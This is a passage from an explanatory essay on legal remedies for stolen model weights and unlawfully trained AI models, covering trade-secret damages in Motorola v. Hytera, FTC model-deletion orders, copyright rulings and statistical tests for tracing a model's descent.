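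So the saving depends heavily on whose staff we assume would have done the work. For a stolen AI model, it would also depend on when the thief would otherwise have trained one, because training costs fall so quickly that a thief who would have waited a year saves much less.

Avoided costs matter most when the thief has sold little or nothing. In *Epic Systems v. Tata*, an earlier Seventh Circuit case, Tata had used stolen documents mainly to compare its own software with Epic's. Epic lost no business, but it still received $140 million for the research costs Tata had avoided. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, allows avoided costs only if the theft harmed the owner beyond its lost profits, for instance by destroying the secret's value. A lab that stole weights only to study them might therefore owe far more in Chicago than in New York.

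A reasonable royalty is the price the two companies would have agreed on if they had negotiated just before the wrongdoing began. Usually they would never have made such a deal, since few companies would license their best technology to their main rival. In December 2020 Norgle refused to ban the radios worldwide, partly because a ban could cause disruption during the pandemic, and let Hytera keep selling them if it paid a royalty. He later set the royalty at $80.32 per radio and $378.16 per repeater, a device that relays radio signals. Those rates were meant to equal all of Hytera's profit, which no real licensee would agree to pay.

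### Who must prove what

The owner has to prove the thief's revenue and connect it to the theft. The thief must then prove its expenses and any share of the profit that came from its own work. Courts call this division apportionment. In the leading case, MGM had used the plot of a play without permission in *Letty Lynton*, a film it released in the early 1930s. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld an award of only 20 per cent of the profits to the playwright's side, because the stars and the production had also drawn audiences.

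A defendant can seek a deduction in two ways. It can show that customers would have bought the product without the stolen part, which lawyers call the but-for test. Hytera failed this test because its radios would not work without Motorola's code, and Norgle seems to have awarded all the profit for that reason alone. A defendant can also argue that its own skill earned some of the money, even if the product, like *Letty Lynton*, could not have existed without the theft. This is the proximate-cause test, and the Seventh Circuit held that Norgle should have given Hytera a chance to meet it.

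Hytera attributed some of its profit to its dealer network, its custom work for clients, the first digital radio of this type with a colour screen, and a radio that is safe to use near explosives. It also said that its radios without Motorola's technology sold for only about 12 per cent less. That comparison is the most useful because it is based on what customers paid. Hytera's margin on the disputed radios was about 37 per cent, so if Motorola's technology accounted for the 12 per cent difference in price, it would account for roughly a third of the profit. However, the cheaper radios were for less demanding buyers, and Hytera might have sold far fewer of the expensive ones without the stolen code.

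Hytera won this argument, but the win did not reduce the DTSA award. Motorola was entitled to the larger of Hytera's profits or the sum of its own lost profits and Hytera's avoided costs. That sum came to $159.8 million, and apportionment does not apply to it. Hytera had not challenged those figures in its opening brief on appeal, so the judges called Norgle's mistake harmless. Motorola had not asked for the extra $24 million, and the award stayed at $135.8 million.

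If a defendant cannot offer a fair basis for dividing the profits, it loses all of them. This is harsh but sensible, because the defendant mixed the stolen work with its own and keeps the accounts. But where the evidence suggests some division, the judge has to attempt one, even if it is rough. One court split the profits equally between the owner of a routine photograph of President Clinton and the artist who had added an alien shaking his hand. Another awarded 0.1 per cent of a brewer's annual profit for a ten-note tune in a beer advertisement.

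A company selling an app built on stolen weights would probably fail the but-for test, as Hytera did, but it could argue that some of its profits came from its interface, further training and sales team. A court could test this more directly than it could with radios, by running the app on a lawful model and measuring how much worse it performed.

### The head start

A trade secret protects its owner only until someone else works it out lawfully, so some courts bar a thief from using it for just as long as independent development would have taken. In *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), a federal appeals court upheld a two-year ban on a company using tape-recorder secrets that its founders had taken from their old employer. The judges thought that allowing the company to use the secrets immediately would reward disloyal employees, but that a permanent ban would discourage research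 and stop engineers from using their skills.

Hytera wanted the same limit applied to the money it had to pay. It argued that it could have developed most of the secrets in under four years, so it should give up only its profits from 2010 to 2014. This would have reduced the DTSA award to zero, because that award covered sales from May 2016 onwards.

Norgle rejected the argument. He held that Illinois courts limit bans to the head-start period but do not have to limit damages to it, because an early entrant can keep the customers it wins after it ends. He also found that Hytera still could not make a comparable radio without Motorola's technology, and he did not believe its experts' claim that it could have launched one within six months.

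The factual finding is less decisive than it sounds, because a company that already has stolen code has little reason to write its own. Hytera's years of failure before the theft are better evidence. An AI lab that had already trained strong models could make the head-start argument more convincingly, especially if several rivals matched the stolen model within a year.

### A hypothetical with numbers

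Suppose a lab steals a model's weights and launches a product with them. The lab would have needed nine more months and $150 million to build an equally good model lawfully. The product brings in $50 million a month, of which $20 million is profit after running costs, and a court decides the case 24 months after the launch.

Suppose also that the owner lost $6 million in profit each month, that a fair royalty would have been 20 per cent of revenue, and that the lab can prove that 40 per cent of its profit came from its own app and sales staff.

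| Measure | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| All the lab's profits | 24 × $20m | $480m |
| Profits less the lab's own share | 60% of $480m | $288m |
| Profits from the head start only | 9 × $20m | $180m |
| Head-start profits less the lab's own share | 60% of $180m | $108m |
| Costs avoided | cost of lawful development | $150m |
| Owner's lost profits plus costs avoided | 24 × $6m + $150m | $294m |
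| Reasonable royalty | 24 × $10m | $240m |

The largest award is more than four times the smallest, and none equals what the lab gained. If the lab had acted lawfully, it would have spent $150 million and then earned $20 million a month for 15 months, for a net gain of $150 million. By stealing, it gained $480 million. The theft was therefore worth $330 million, the sum of nine months of early profits and the avoided costs.

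Those two sums can be added without double counting, because the lab would have had to pay for development before it could earn anything from the tenth month on. Norgle's objection applies to adding the avoided costs to all 24 months of profits, which would give $630 million.

Under the Seventh Circuit's method, the owner would get $294 million, the larger of that amount and $288 million. The lab would still be $36 million better off from the theft unless the court added punitive damages, which could reach $588 million. The lab's real gain would be larger if launching early won it lasting customers. If a late launch would have earned only $15 million a month, the theft was worth $405 million.

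Under all these awards, the lab keeps the model unless a court also orders it destroyed. A nine-month sales ban starting at the judgment might also achieve little, because the stolen model would be two years old by then and the lab would probably have moved its customers to a successor. The ban would hurt the lab only if it covered the successor too.

### The redesigned radios

Hytera started redesigning its radios within months of the verdict and launched their successor, the H-Series, in October 2021. It told customers that it had built the new radios from the ground up in a "clean room", an arrangement in which programmers see only a description of what the software must do, and never the original code.

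In *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge Martha Pacold, who took over the case when Norgle retired, found that Hytera had begun with 1.3 million lines of existing code, which its own expert admitted was "not clean". Hytera then removed more than 500,000 lines and added more than 300,000. Only one of its teams worked in isolation. Others included engineers who had worked on the old radios and could still open the old files. An early planning document listed eight of Motorola's trade secrets as needing no rewriting.

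Some of the changes only renamed functions or deleted the notes that recorded the code's history. Courthouse News reported that Pacold called many of the changes "merely cosmetic" and wrote that Hytera had often swapped in equivalent parts without changing the underlying structure. She ordered Hytera to pay $59.3 million in royalties and $11.2 million in interest. Hytera must also pay royalties on later H-Series sales, according to Critical Comms' *Hytera continues to use Motorola's trade secrets, court finds*.

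Pacold asked whether the new radios were "substantially like" the old ones. *Hytera redesign falls flat in US, generating $70+ million award for Motorola* (Ritti, 2025) points out that this is a looser standard than the two-step test courts use for redesigned products in patent cases. The looser standard suits software, where a programmer can change thousands of lines without changing what the program does. It would suit AI models even better, because a little further training can alter every weight and leave the model's abilities much the same.

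But this time Motorola had the burden of proof. Norgle had refused to make Hytera show that the H-Series contained nothing stolen, and a finding of contempt requires clear and convincing evidence. Motorola needed several experts, a week-long hearing and access to the new source code. Almost four years passed between the launch and the ruling.

### Getting Hytera to pay

In 2022 Hytera failed to deposit about $49 million in royalties. It paid in September 2023, only after Pacold had held it in contempt and decided to ban its radio sales worldwide until it did.

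Hytera had meanwhile sued in Shenzhen, without telling Motorola or the American court, for a declaration that the H-Series was lawful. Pacold ordered Hytera to drop the case, but it did not. Pacold (2024) then imposed penalties in *Order for Contempt Sanctions* that included a worldwide ban on Hytera's two-way radio sales and a fine of $1 million a day. The appeals court suspended both after little more than a week, according to Urgent Communications' *Hytera back in business, as appeals court halts sanctions*.

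The criminal case added a fine far below the range the Justice Department calculated under the sentencing guidelines. Hytera pleaded guilty in January 2025 to conspiring to steal trade secrets, under an agreement that capped its fine at $60 million. The department's range was $453.78 million to $907.56 million, according to Critical Comms' *Hytera pleads guilty to conspiring to steal tech from Motorola*. In March 2026 a judge fined the company $50 million and put it on probation for five years, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois announced in *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026).

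The judge in that case put Motorola's lost profits at $214 million, far above Norgle's $86.2 million, probably because the conspiracy lasted much longer than the three years covered by the DTSA award. Hytera owed no further restitution because its payments in the civil case already exceeded the $214 million. It had made those payments unwillingly, and the Seventh Circuit wrote in 2024 that Hytera had obstructed attempts to determine its assets and ability to pay.

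The DTSA award of $407.4 million is about one and a half times the profit Hytera made on the disputed radios up to June 2019. But Hytera was able to use that profit for years, and Motorola's expert testified that Hytera spent some of its revenue buying other companies. Hytera still has those companies, along with a worldwide customer base it built partly on stolen code.

### Stopping imports

An import ban depends less on the thief's cooperation, because American customs officers enforce it. Under section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the US International Trade Commission (ITC) can exclude goods from the country if unfair methods of competition threaten to injure an American industry. The ITC has long applied this power to stolen trade secrets, and in 2011 a court considered whether it could do so when the whole theft took place abroad.

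TianRui, a Chinese manufacturer, failed to get a licence for the American company Amsted's process for making cast steel railway wheels. It then hired nine employees from a Chinese firm that had a licence and soon began making wheels by Amsted's method, according to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Holds That The ITC Has Jurisdiction Over Foreign Trade Secret*. The ITC found that TianRui had taken more than 100 trade secrets, and it barred the wheels from import into the United States.

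In *TianRui Group Co. Ltd. v. International Trade Commission*, Bryson (2011) upheld the ban for a divided Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews ITC decisions. The majority reasoned that Congress cannot have been thinking only of conduct at home, because section 337 concerns importation, "an inherently international transaction" (Orrick, *The Federal Circuit Paves the Way for the International Trade Commission*, 2011). Judge Moore dissented, mainly because TianRui had done everything in China. The law professor Field, in *TianRui*, rightly sided with the majority. The ban kept TianRui's wheels out of the American market but did not stop the company from making them or selling them in China.

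Unlike imported railway wheels, model weights downloaded from abroad would fall outside the ITC's power. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), the Federal Circuit held that the ITC's power over imported "articles" covers physical objects and not data sent over the internet. The data in that case were digital models of patients' teeth, which a company had sent from Pakistan to Texas. If American customers use an AI model on a foreign server, its weights never enter the United States.

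The ITC could still exclude a phone, car or robot with a stolen model installed. But TianRui faced a limited exclusion order, which covers only the goods of the companies named in the case. If the thief published the weights, thousands of manufacturers might use them, and customs officers would have to find out which model each device was running.

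## Orders to delete models built on unlawful data

Judge Norgle let Hytera go on selling its radios as long as it paid a royalty. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has been stricter with some companies that use AI, and since 2019 has ordered them to destroy models trained on data they had no right to use. The data was personal information, and most of the models were small and specialised. Still, no other American agency has so regularly taken away a capability because of how a company got it.

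### The FTC's orders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and used it to train algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertisements. It had falsely told some of these users that it would not collect information that identified them. In November 2019 the FTC ordered it to delete the data and any "work product, including any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part" from the data. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) identifies this as the first order of its kind. The order had little practical effect because Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt the year before.

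Everalbum ran a photo-storage app and used its customers' photos to train face-recognition software, which it also offered to businesses. It misled customers about their control over this use of their photos, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with the photos. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so.

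*Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Lee, 2025) counts at least nine settlements with similar terms after Cambridge Analytica. They include one with Weight Watchers over children's data and one with the camera maker Ring, which had to delete its models only if that was technically feasible. The data brokers Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics received their orders in January 2025. But the FTC did not always ask for deletion. After Amazon unlawfully kept recordings of children talking to Alexa, the 2023 order barred it from using such recordings to train models in future but let it keep its existing models.

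No court has reviewed any of these orders. Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case, and the other companies settled. Belkadi and Jasserand (2023) point out in *From Algorithmic Destruction to Algorithmic Imprint* that this leaves little information about the FTC's legal reasoning.

The FTC had a practical reason to favor deletion orders. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency's main power to seek injunctions did not let it make companies hand over money. Wilf-Townsend thinks deletion orders survive that ruling because they take no money and concern only the future use of a model. The law professor Margot Kaminski, writing in Jotwell, suggests that the commissioners who promoted deletion may have been trying to replace the power they had lost.

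The FTC now seems less keen on deletion orders. In December 2025 it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI company, because the order unduly burdened innovation, according to *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026). On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people viewed deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures". *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) took his remark as a sign that the agency might drop these remedies.

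The same day, the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group. In 2014 OkCupid had given about three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in breach of its own privacy policy. The settlement forbids OkCupid and Match to misrepresent how they handle personal data (Bloomberg Government, *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection*, 2026). They paid no penalty. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of anything, told the agency in April that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*). Face recognition has improved so much since 2014 that Clarifai probably lost very little by deleting them.

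### Why deleting the data is not enough

Once a company has trained a model on data, it can delete the data and keep most of the benefit. It can also use the old model to help train the next one.

The model can continue to harm people too. Some models reproduce parts of their training data word for word. Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 such passages from ChatGPT, and other tests have produced names and addresses. A model can also be used to infer private details, such as a person's health or religion, even if that person was never in the data.

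A large enough fine could deter a company just as well as a deletion order, but regulators rarely know how large the fine must be. In 2019 the FTC fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because the fine did nothing about the value the data had added to YouTube's prediction algorithm. A company can treat a fine as a business expense if it expects to earn more from the model than it will pay.

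Deletion also lets the regulator avoid calculating the company's gain, which took up years of the Motorola litigation. This works well when the model roughly represents what the company gained, as Everalbum's probably did.

### The "no bad bytes" objection

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" creates what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a whole model must be deleted if any unlawful data was used to build it, however little that data contributed.

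OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009 per cent of that. Without them, GPT-4 would be a little worse at discussing *Hamlet* and no worse at writing software or translating contracts. If using them had been unlawful, OpenAI would still have to destroy the model under the FTC's wording, as it would if the unlawful data were a single 500-word blog post.

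Deletion can be out of proportion to the wrong, and this matters more as private parties start asking for it. The FTC can choose suitable cases, but anyone with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement far larger than their loss. Wilf-Townsend also dislikes the term "algorithmic disgorgement" for this reason, because disgorgement takes only the profit attributable to the wrong and not the whole model.

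He proposes that judges start with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is normally appropriate. If not, judges should still consider three things before ruling out deletion.

- Culpability. A company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly deserves less protection than one that bought a dataset in good faith.
- The balance of hardships. The judge compares what deletion would cost the company with the harm the model would do if it survived, and also considers customers and the public.
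- Alternatives. The company might be able to filter the model's outputs, train it further, make it "unlearn" particular material, or pay a fee whenever it produces something close to the owner's work. Unlearning methods still work imperfectly and can make the model worse at other tasks.

The second consideration comes from older property disputes. If a builder unknowingly extends a large building slightly over a neighbour's land, courts usually let it stand and make the builder pay. Someone who mistakes another person's timber for their own and makes something valuable from it can often keep the result and pay for the timber. Courts are much less forgiving of people who knew the land or timber belonged to someone else.

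Kaminski objects that estimating the unlawful share brings back the valuation problem that deletion was supposed to avoid. That is a serious problem when the data supplied perhaps a fifth or a third of the value. But it is clear without economic analysis that one novel contributed little to GPT-4, and that Cambridge Analytica's algorithms depended on the Facebook data. Wilf-Townsend's test is still much better than a rule that treats those two cases alike.

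### From disgorgement to product recall

Lee objects that regulators and litigants now ask for deletion when nobody did anything wrong in making the model. The turning point was the FTC's 2024 order against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. Rite Aid had used face recognition from an outside supplier to look for shoplifters, and the system wrongly flagged innocent customers. The FTC's complaint was about how Rite Aid used the system, but the FTC still ordered the company to delete the photos and videos involved and any models derived from them, and to ask anyone it had shared them with to do the same.

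Lee argues that two remedies now share one name. The first takes away the benefit of unlawful data, and the second removes something dangerous from use, like a product recall, whether or not anybody broke the law in making it. A recall ought to target the dangerous product, but the order against Rite Aid covered models trained on Rite Aid's images, and those were not necessarily the models that had misidentified its customers. Kaminski notes in her account of Lee's work that product recalls also come in degrees, from warning labels and repairs to refunds and a halt to production.

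Lee also points out that AI systems combine parts from many companies, so deleting a model can burden businesses that only built on it while barely affecting the wrongdoer. The OkCupid case fits this quite well, since Clarifai gave up its models and OkCupid paid nothing. But Clarifai had benefited from the photos for years, and even if it was innocent, that alone would not give it a right to keep what it gained.

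The distinction also matters for stolen models. A stolen copy that works exactly like the original isn't defective, so the justification for deleting it has to be the theft itself. If someone removes a model's safeguards and it helps people build weapons, a government would have grounds for a recall whether that person stole the model or bought it lawfully.

### The fruit of the poisonous tree

American criminal courts have spent a century deciding how much evidence to exclude when the police obtain some of it illegally. Prosecutors generally cannot use the illegally obtained evidence at trial, or further evidence that it led to. Lawyers call this further evidence the "fruit of the poisonous tree", where the tree is the illegal search.

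The rule goes back to *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), in which federal officers took a company's papers without legal authority. A court ordered the papers returned, but the officers had already photographed and copied them, and prosecutors used the copies to demand the originals. The Supreme Court held that the government could not use what it had learned from its own wrong in this way. Otherwise, it could have broken the law, returned the papers and still benefited from what it had learned.

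There are three main exceptions.

- Independent source. Prosecutors can use a fact if the government also learned it lawfully. The Supreme Court already allowed for this in *Silverthorne*.
- Inevitable discovery. Prosecutors can use evidence that the police would have found lawfully anyway. In *Nix v. Williams* (1984), a detective improperly got a murder suspect to lead officers to a child's body. About 200 volunteers were already searching a few miles away and would soon have found it, so the Court allowed the evidence.
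- Attenuation. Sometimes the link between the wrong and the evidence becomes too weak to matter, because of the passage of time or someone's free choice. In *Wong Sun v. United States* (1963), a man whom officers had arrested unlawfully went home, came back voluntarily several days later and made a statement. The Court allowed it.

The rule is narrower than its name suggests. It exists mainly to deter police misconduct, so it does not generally cover evidence that a private burglar finds and hands over. It also protects only the person whose rights the police violated. In *Wong Sun*, prosecutors could not use a packet of heroin against the man whose unlawful arrest had led to it, but they could use the same heroin against Wong Sun. Judges applying the rule stop one party from using the evidence in one trial, but they do not destroy it.

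### Models trained on other models

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, propose adapting the rule to AI. To win a copyright case, an author normally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. But a developer could train one model on pirated novels, use its outputs to train a second, and use the second to train a third. The third model may depend heavily on the novels even though no author could find a recognisable passage in its output. Mukherjee and Chang call this "copyright laundering". Their rule would be based on the model's descent from the novels rather than its similarity to them.

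The rule would apply only after a court has found that the developer of the first model infringed copyright by training it. The author would then have to show that a later model is "principally derived" from the first. A later model meets this test if it started from the first one's weights, was made by merging those weights with another model's, or learned from the first by distillation. It also meets the test if a "material portion" of its training data came from the first one's outputs, which seems much easier to show than "principally" suggests. If a model has separate components, a judge could treat each one on its own.

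If the author shows all this, the court presumes that the later model is tainted unless its developer proves otherwise. Placing the burden on the developer is fairer because the developer keeps the training records. American patent law has a similar presumption for cases where a patent owner cannot find out how a rival makes a product.

A developer could rebut the presumption by proving either that the model has a separate and lawful origin or that it has removed the taint. To prove a lawful origin, it could produce records, including a full list of its training data and the model's earlier versions. To remove the taint, it could retrain from scratch on lawful data or use an unlearning method that independent testers have checked.

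If the developer fails, the judge would choose from remedies that include disabling the affected component, imposing a head-start ban like the one in *Winston Research*, and ordering royalties or a share of the profits. The judge would order destruction only in exceptional cases, such as deliberate and continuing infringement.

Mukherjee and Chang compare the two ways of rebutting the presumption to independent source and attenuation. The comparison to attenuation is loose, because they require an actual cure, while in *Wong Sun* the passage of a few days and a voluntary choice were enough. They include no equivalent of inevitable discovery, so a developer could not clear its model by showing that it would soon have built an equally good one. That argument could affect only the length of a ban. This limit seems right, because the police in *Nix* gained almost nothing from their violation,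 while an AI company can gain months of sales.

The weakest part of the proposal is the court finding that triggers it. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that an author can rely on that finding in later cases only against the same developer or someone closely connected with it. If an unrelated company built the third model, that company could dispute the whole question again.

The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley had warned against a rule of this kind in *The Fruit of the Poisonous Tree in IP Law* (2017). Copyright liability has generally depended on whether the final product infringes, and a developer may sometimes copy software to study it and then write a lawful program of its own. Lemley worried that a strict rule would penalise valuable products that infringe nothing. According to Mukherjee and Chang, he would instead consider the wrongdoer's state of mind, how likely anyone was to detect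 the infringement, and how much the final product contributed of its own.

Mukherjee and Chang reply that these questions cannot be answered after several generations of models. They are probably right about the third, since nobody can say what one set of novels contributed to a model two generations later. But if the contribution is that hard to find, it may also be very small, and their rule would resolve that uncertainty against the developer.

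### Applying the tests to stolen weights

Most of these difficulties are smaller when someone steals a complete set of weights. On the day of the theft, all of the stolen copy's value comes from the theft, so it easily passes Wilf-Townsend's first test. Deletion is also less wasteful than usual, because the owner still has the original and only the thief's additions are lost.

The thief will usually add something to the stolen model. If it steals a model that cost $150 million to develop and spends $10 million on further training, it has paid about 6 per cent of the total cost. Cost is only a rough guide to value, since a cheap final round of training can turn a raw model into a product that people will pay for. But even if the thief's share of the value were much larger, deliberate theft would count heavily against the thief under Wilf-Townsend's test. The thief would also do badly under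 Lemley's questions, because it acted knowingly, was unlikely to be caught and contributed little.

Mukherjee and Chang's rule would need some changes to cover stolen weights, because it starts from a finding of copyright infringement. It is doubtful that copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them, so a court would have to start from trade-secret theft instead. With that change, the rule fits closely. A model that begins from stolen weights is "principally derived" from them. Because the weights are the whole model, the thief could not sensibly unlearn them and would have to train a new model from scratch.

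The table assumes that the owner can prove where each model came from and that courts would extend both the FTC's wording and Mukherjee and Chang's rule to weights.

| Model | FTC's wording | Wilf-Townsend's test | Mukherjee and Chang's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the stolen weights | Delete | Delete | Tainted, with no realistic rebuttal |
| Copy that the thief has trained further | Delete | Almost always delete | Tainted until the thief rebuilds it from scratch |
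| The thief's new model, trained partly on the stolen model's outputs | Delete | Depends on how much the outputs contributed and on the thief's conduct | Presumed tainted if the outputs were a material part of the training data |
| A customer's model, adapted from the stolen one in good faith | An order against the thief does not bind the customer | Probably delete, because most of the value is stolen | Presumed tainted, but the judge can choose a milder remedy |

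The customer's case is the hardest to settle. The carpenter who used someone else's timber by mistake could keep the result because the work was worth far more than the wood, but a customer who lightly adapts a stolen model has added little. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive offers a reasonable compromise. Under it, courts can order the destruction of goods that "significantly" benefit from a stolen secret, a more sensible threshold than "in part". Someone who acquired the secret in good faith can ask to pay compensation instead, if destruction would cause them disproportionate harm and money would reasonably satisfy the owner. It is less clear whether a model counts as "goods".

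A deletion order also works only if the copies are found. Everalbum and Clarifai both reported their own compliance, and such reports can be false, as Linwei Ding's was. If a thief publishes the weights, an order against the thief will not bind the thousands of people who download them.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic made the largest payment so far over unlawfully acquired training data, but it did not have to delete its models. The company had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries, and the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued. In 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, which American copyright law permits without the owner's consent, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not fair use. He did not decide whether downloading pirated copies purely for training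 would have been lawful, according to Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026).

In a copyright settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion (about $3,000 for each of 482,460 books) and to destroy the original pirated files and its copies of them, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025) reported. At trial, a jury could have awarded up to $150,000 per book for wilful infringement, for a theoretical maximum of $72 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

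None of the reported terms requires Anthropic to delete or retrain a model. Anthropic paid a record sum and went on selling Claude, whereas Everalbum had to delete its models but paid no fine. Alsup's ruling explains much of the difference. He had found the training lawful, so the authors who sued had little basis to demand that Anthropic destroy its models.

Mukherjee and Chang would treat a model as poisoned if its developer trained it on pirated copies, even if the training had a transformative purpose. But their rule applies only if a court finds against the model. Anthropic's settlement closed the case without setting a precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. Under their rule, a rich developer could therefore protect all its later models by settling early.

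Someone who stole model weights could not use Anthropic's fair use defence. Judge Alsup compared training to a person reading books and later writing something new, but running a copied model does not transform what was copied.

### Is a model itself a copy?

When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no court had ruled on whether to order a model's deletion. The New York Times had requested a deletion order in its lawsuit against OpenAI, relying on a section of the US Copyright Act that lets judges order the destruction of unlawful copies and the items used to make them. The most relevant rulings since, in Germany and Britain, concern whether a model contains copies of its training data. None is reported to have included a deletion order.

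On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes image generators. The judge held that Stability's model was not an "infringing copy", because it had never contained or stored Getty's pictures, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*.

A week later, a Munich court reached the opposite result about two OpenAI models that could reproduce German song lyrics. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court held that the models' weights contained the lyrics, even if only as probabilities, and that this was an unlawful reproduction. A Munich court has since found that two versions of the music generator Suno contained six well-known songs. GEMA, the German music-rights organisation, had sued for an injunction, disclosure and damages, and won on most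 points, according to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the Munich judges had evidence that the models could reproduce the songs. But the German view could have larger consequences, because German copyright law entitles an owner to demand the destruction of unlawful copies unless that would be disproportionate. Courts must also consider the interests of third parties. A songwriter who asked a German court to destroy a whole language model over the lyrics of nine songs would probably lose because the remedy would be disproportionate, for much the same reasons that Wilf-Townsend gives.

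## Leaked weights and the tests for a model's descent

The AI developers NovelAI, Meta and Mistral lost control of model weights between 2022 and 2024, and people used the copies and built new models from them. Anyone who wants to act against a later model first has to show that it descends from leaked weights.

### Three leaks

NovelAI sells AI-written stories and AI-drawn anime pictures. In October 2022, days after it launched its image generator, an intruder broke into its code repositories, and people were soon sharing the generator's weights by torrent. NovelAI confirmed the break-in and said the leak contained proprietary software and source code. Its statement did not mention weights, which may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count the case as a confirmed theft of weights. Hobbyists ran the leaked model at home and merged it with other models, and users widely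 believe that many of the free anime models released the following year descend from it.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. It sent the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later someone posted a torrent link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent copyright notices to sites that hosted copies or download tools, but it could not stop the torrent. Within weeks volunteers had LLaMA running on laptops, and other developers were training their own versions. One of these, Vicuna, was first released only as the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to obtain LLaMA's weights themselves. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 free for most commercial uses, which removed most of the reason to use the leaked model.

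At the end of January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had made by training Llama 2 further. He did not demand its removal, but suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral. Hobbyists fine-tuned miqu and merged it with other models. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues later tested a copy and confirmed in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) that it was related to Llama 2.

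None of the three owners appears to have sued anyone over the copies, and all three protected their business mainly by releasing better models. A leaked frontier model would probably spread less among hobbyists, because few of them own enough chips to run it. Its most likely users would be companies that rent out models, and they are easier to find and sue than hobbyists.

### Fine-tuning and merging

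Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at conversation. It usually changes each weight only slightly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 whose weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with the original's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are exactly proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

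Merging combines several models by averaging their weights. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in a base model, 0.52 in a version fine-tuned for conversation and 0.47 in a version fine-tuned for mathematics. An equal merge of the two fine-tuned versions sets it to 0.495. Averaging every weight this way often gives the merged model some of the skills of both. Merging needs no training, so people can do it without expensive chips. It normally works only for models with a common base, because the weights of unrelated models do not correspond to each other.

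An investigator can sometimes work out the recipe of a merge afterwards. The parents are nearly identical, so Bin Adil and Aamir subtract the common base from every model and compare only the changes that fine-tuning made. They then look for the proportions *a* and *b* that fit best:

merged − base ≈ *a* × (parent 1 − base) + *b* × (parent 2 − base)

A merge of three parents has a third term. The maker of Monarch-7B, one such model, had published its proportions as 36, 34 and 30 per cent. Bin Adil and Aamir calculated 37.1, 34.7 and 29.1 per cent from a sample of its weights. The method gives the true proportions only if the investigator already has the right parent models to compare.

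Even an engineer who knows the recipe for a merge cannot remove the stolen model and keep what the merge added. If a merge is 40 per cent stolen model and 60 per cent lawful model, subtracting the stolen share and rescaling the rest gives exactly the lawful model that existed before the merge. The problem is worse if the common base was stolen, because both parents then contain it. Subtracting the base leaves only a list of small changes, which is useless on its own, like Vicuna's list without LLaMA. An order to remove the stolen part of a merged model is therefore, in effect, an order to delete the merged model.

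### Comparing weights

The tests for descent work because chance decides which parts of a model do which jobs. A model's layers contain thousands of small calculating units, and swapping two of them along with all their connections would not change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately on the same text can end up with similar abilities, but unit 17 in one will have no particular relation to unit 17 in the other. In a copy, unit 17 still does the same job, even after a good deal of further training.

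Zhu and colleagues turn this into a probability by shuffling. They measure how similar two models' weights are, then put one model's units in a random order and measure again. If the models are unrelated, the original order is just another random order and should match no better than the shuffled ones. If it matches better than 99 shuffled versions, the p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this good between unrelated models, is 1 in 100.

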